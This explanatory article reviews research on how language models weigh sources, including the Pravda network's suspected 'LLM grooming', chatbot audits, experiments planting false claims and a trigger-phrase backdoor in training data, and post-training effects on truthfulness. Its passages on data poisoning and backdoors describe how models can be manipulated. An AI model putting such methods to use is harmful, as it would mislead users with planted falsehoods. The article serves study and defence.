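The three models that reason before answering (all except GPT-4o) were good at choosing between two contradictory answers. They were much worse at leaving a question unanswered when the only source was fiction. In one case, Gemini's reasoning included the point that fan fiction isn't a factual source, but its summary still named a grant programme that appeared only in the story. All the models could identify the better source when asked directly.

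These studies differ on what a model should do when documents conflict with its memory. The review *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that some experiments reward a model for following any document it receives, while others reward it for rejecting false ones. It proposes testing the same question with both a genuine update and a plausible false one, to see whether the model changes its answer only when it should.

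### Flooding the web with false claims

If models respond to repetition, someone could try to change their answers by publishing the same claim many times. The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Russian websites. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit that studies disinformation, estimated the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. The sites have few human readers, so the organisation suspects they are partly aimed at AI systems, a tactic it calls "LLM grooming".

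In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of their answers. That August, Maxim Alyukov and colleagues reported in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* that the four chatbots they tested repeated false claims in only 5% of answers. Those chatbots referred to the network's sites in 8% of answers, usually with a warning that the information was disputed.

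The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. NewsGuard tested each claim with three kinds of prompt: a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a request from someone who wanted to spread it. Two thirds of its prompts therefore pushed the chatbot towards the false answer, so its figure is a better measure of how chatbots respond to pressure than of what an ordinary user sees.

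Alyukov and colleagues also doubt that flooding works by volume alone. In their tests, the network's sites appeared mainly in answers about obscure claims that reliable outlets had hardly covered, gaps they call data voids. For example, a hundred false articles would make up 1% of the text on a subject with 9,900 accurate ones, but 95% on a subject with only five. On this view, a network gets into answers where it has little competition, and a few accurate articles on the neglected subject could help a lot.

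A broader NewsGuard audit shows how easily such figures can mislead. In August 2025, leading chatbots repeated false claims about the news in response to 35% of prompts, up from 18% a year earlier. But they declined to answer 31% of prompts in 2024 and none in 2025. Among the prompts they answered, the rate rose less sharply, from 26% to 35%.

These audits tested finished products, many of which search the web, so they can't show whether a false claim came from the model's training or from a page it had just retrieved.

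Experiments show that small amounts of text planted in training data can change what a model writes. In a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Daniel Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001% of a model's training tokens with false claims about vaccines, which took about 2,000 articles. Harmful answers increased by about 5%. Later that year, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 documents were enough to make models produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a certain phrase. The number was about the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters.

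In the second experiment, the trigger phrase appeared nowhere else in the corpus, so the attackers had written all the text that contained it. On a well-covered subject, their pages would be mixed with many written by other people, so the result doesn't show that 250 web pages could change a model's output on every subject. Neither experiment tested whether the text would survive a developer's filters, which remove many near-identical pages.

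### Scientific consensus and a divided public

On some questions, models give the scientists' answer even though much of the public disagrees. In 2014 Pew Research Center surveys, 88% of American scientists said that genetically modified food is safe to eat, while 37% of American adults said it was safe and 57% said it was unsafe. Hausfather's observations suggest that assistants usually give the scientists' answer on climate change as well.

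The corpus can produce this result without any preference for truth, because some people contribute more text than others. In the example of genetically modified food, the people who think it is safe would produce more text than those who think it is unsafe if they wrote just over 1.54 times as much per person (57/37). The ratio is probably much higher in textbooks and research articles, which quality filters also favour.

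A corpus also contains arguments and evidence that most people have never read. In a 2024 study in *Science*, Thomas Costello and colleagues instructed GPT-4 Turbo to argue against conspiracy theories with people who believed them. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and judged 127 of them true and one misleading. This shows that the model had plenty of accurate material to draw on, though not which side it would take without that instruction.

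Post-training can then make the accurate answer more likely. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the base and post-trained models did equally well on average on multiple-choice exams, so post-training seems to have added little knowledge. On TruthfulQA, however, the base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, while the post-trained model was much better. Most likely, the base model had already learned many of the right answers, and post-training made it give them instead of popular mistakes. OpenAI didn't check whether the post-training data included questions from the test, which could have inflated the gain.

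Post-training doesn't always make a model more truthful. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI found small improvements on TruthfulQA for most of the models it tested, but its smallest model got slightly worse with one version of the training. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) found that accuracy on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA fell by an average of 25% after smaller open models were trained on general human preferences. Most of the drop came in the first stage, when the models learned to imitate example answers. The training data favored helpful and harmless replies, which aren't necessarily the most accurate.

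Even GPT-4's improvement was uneven. After post-training, it rejected the saying that you can't teach an old dog new tricks. But when OpenAI asked for the surname of an American rock singer named Elvis who was the son of an actor, it chose Presley. The right answer was Perkins, who is much less famous.
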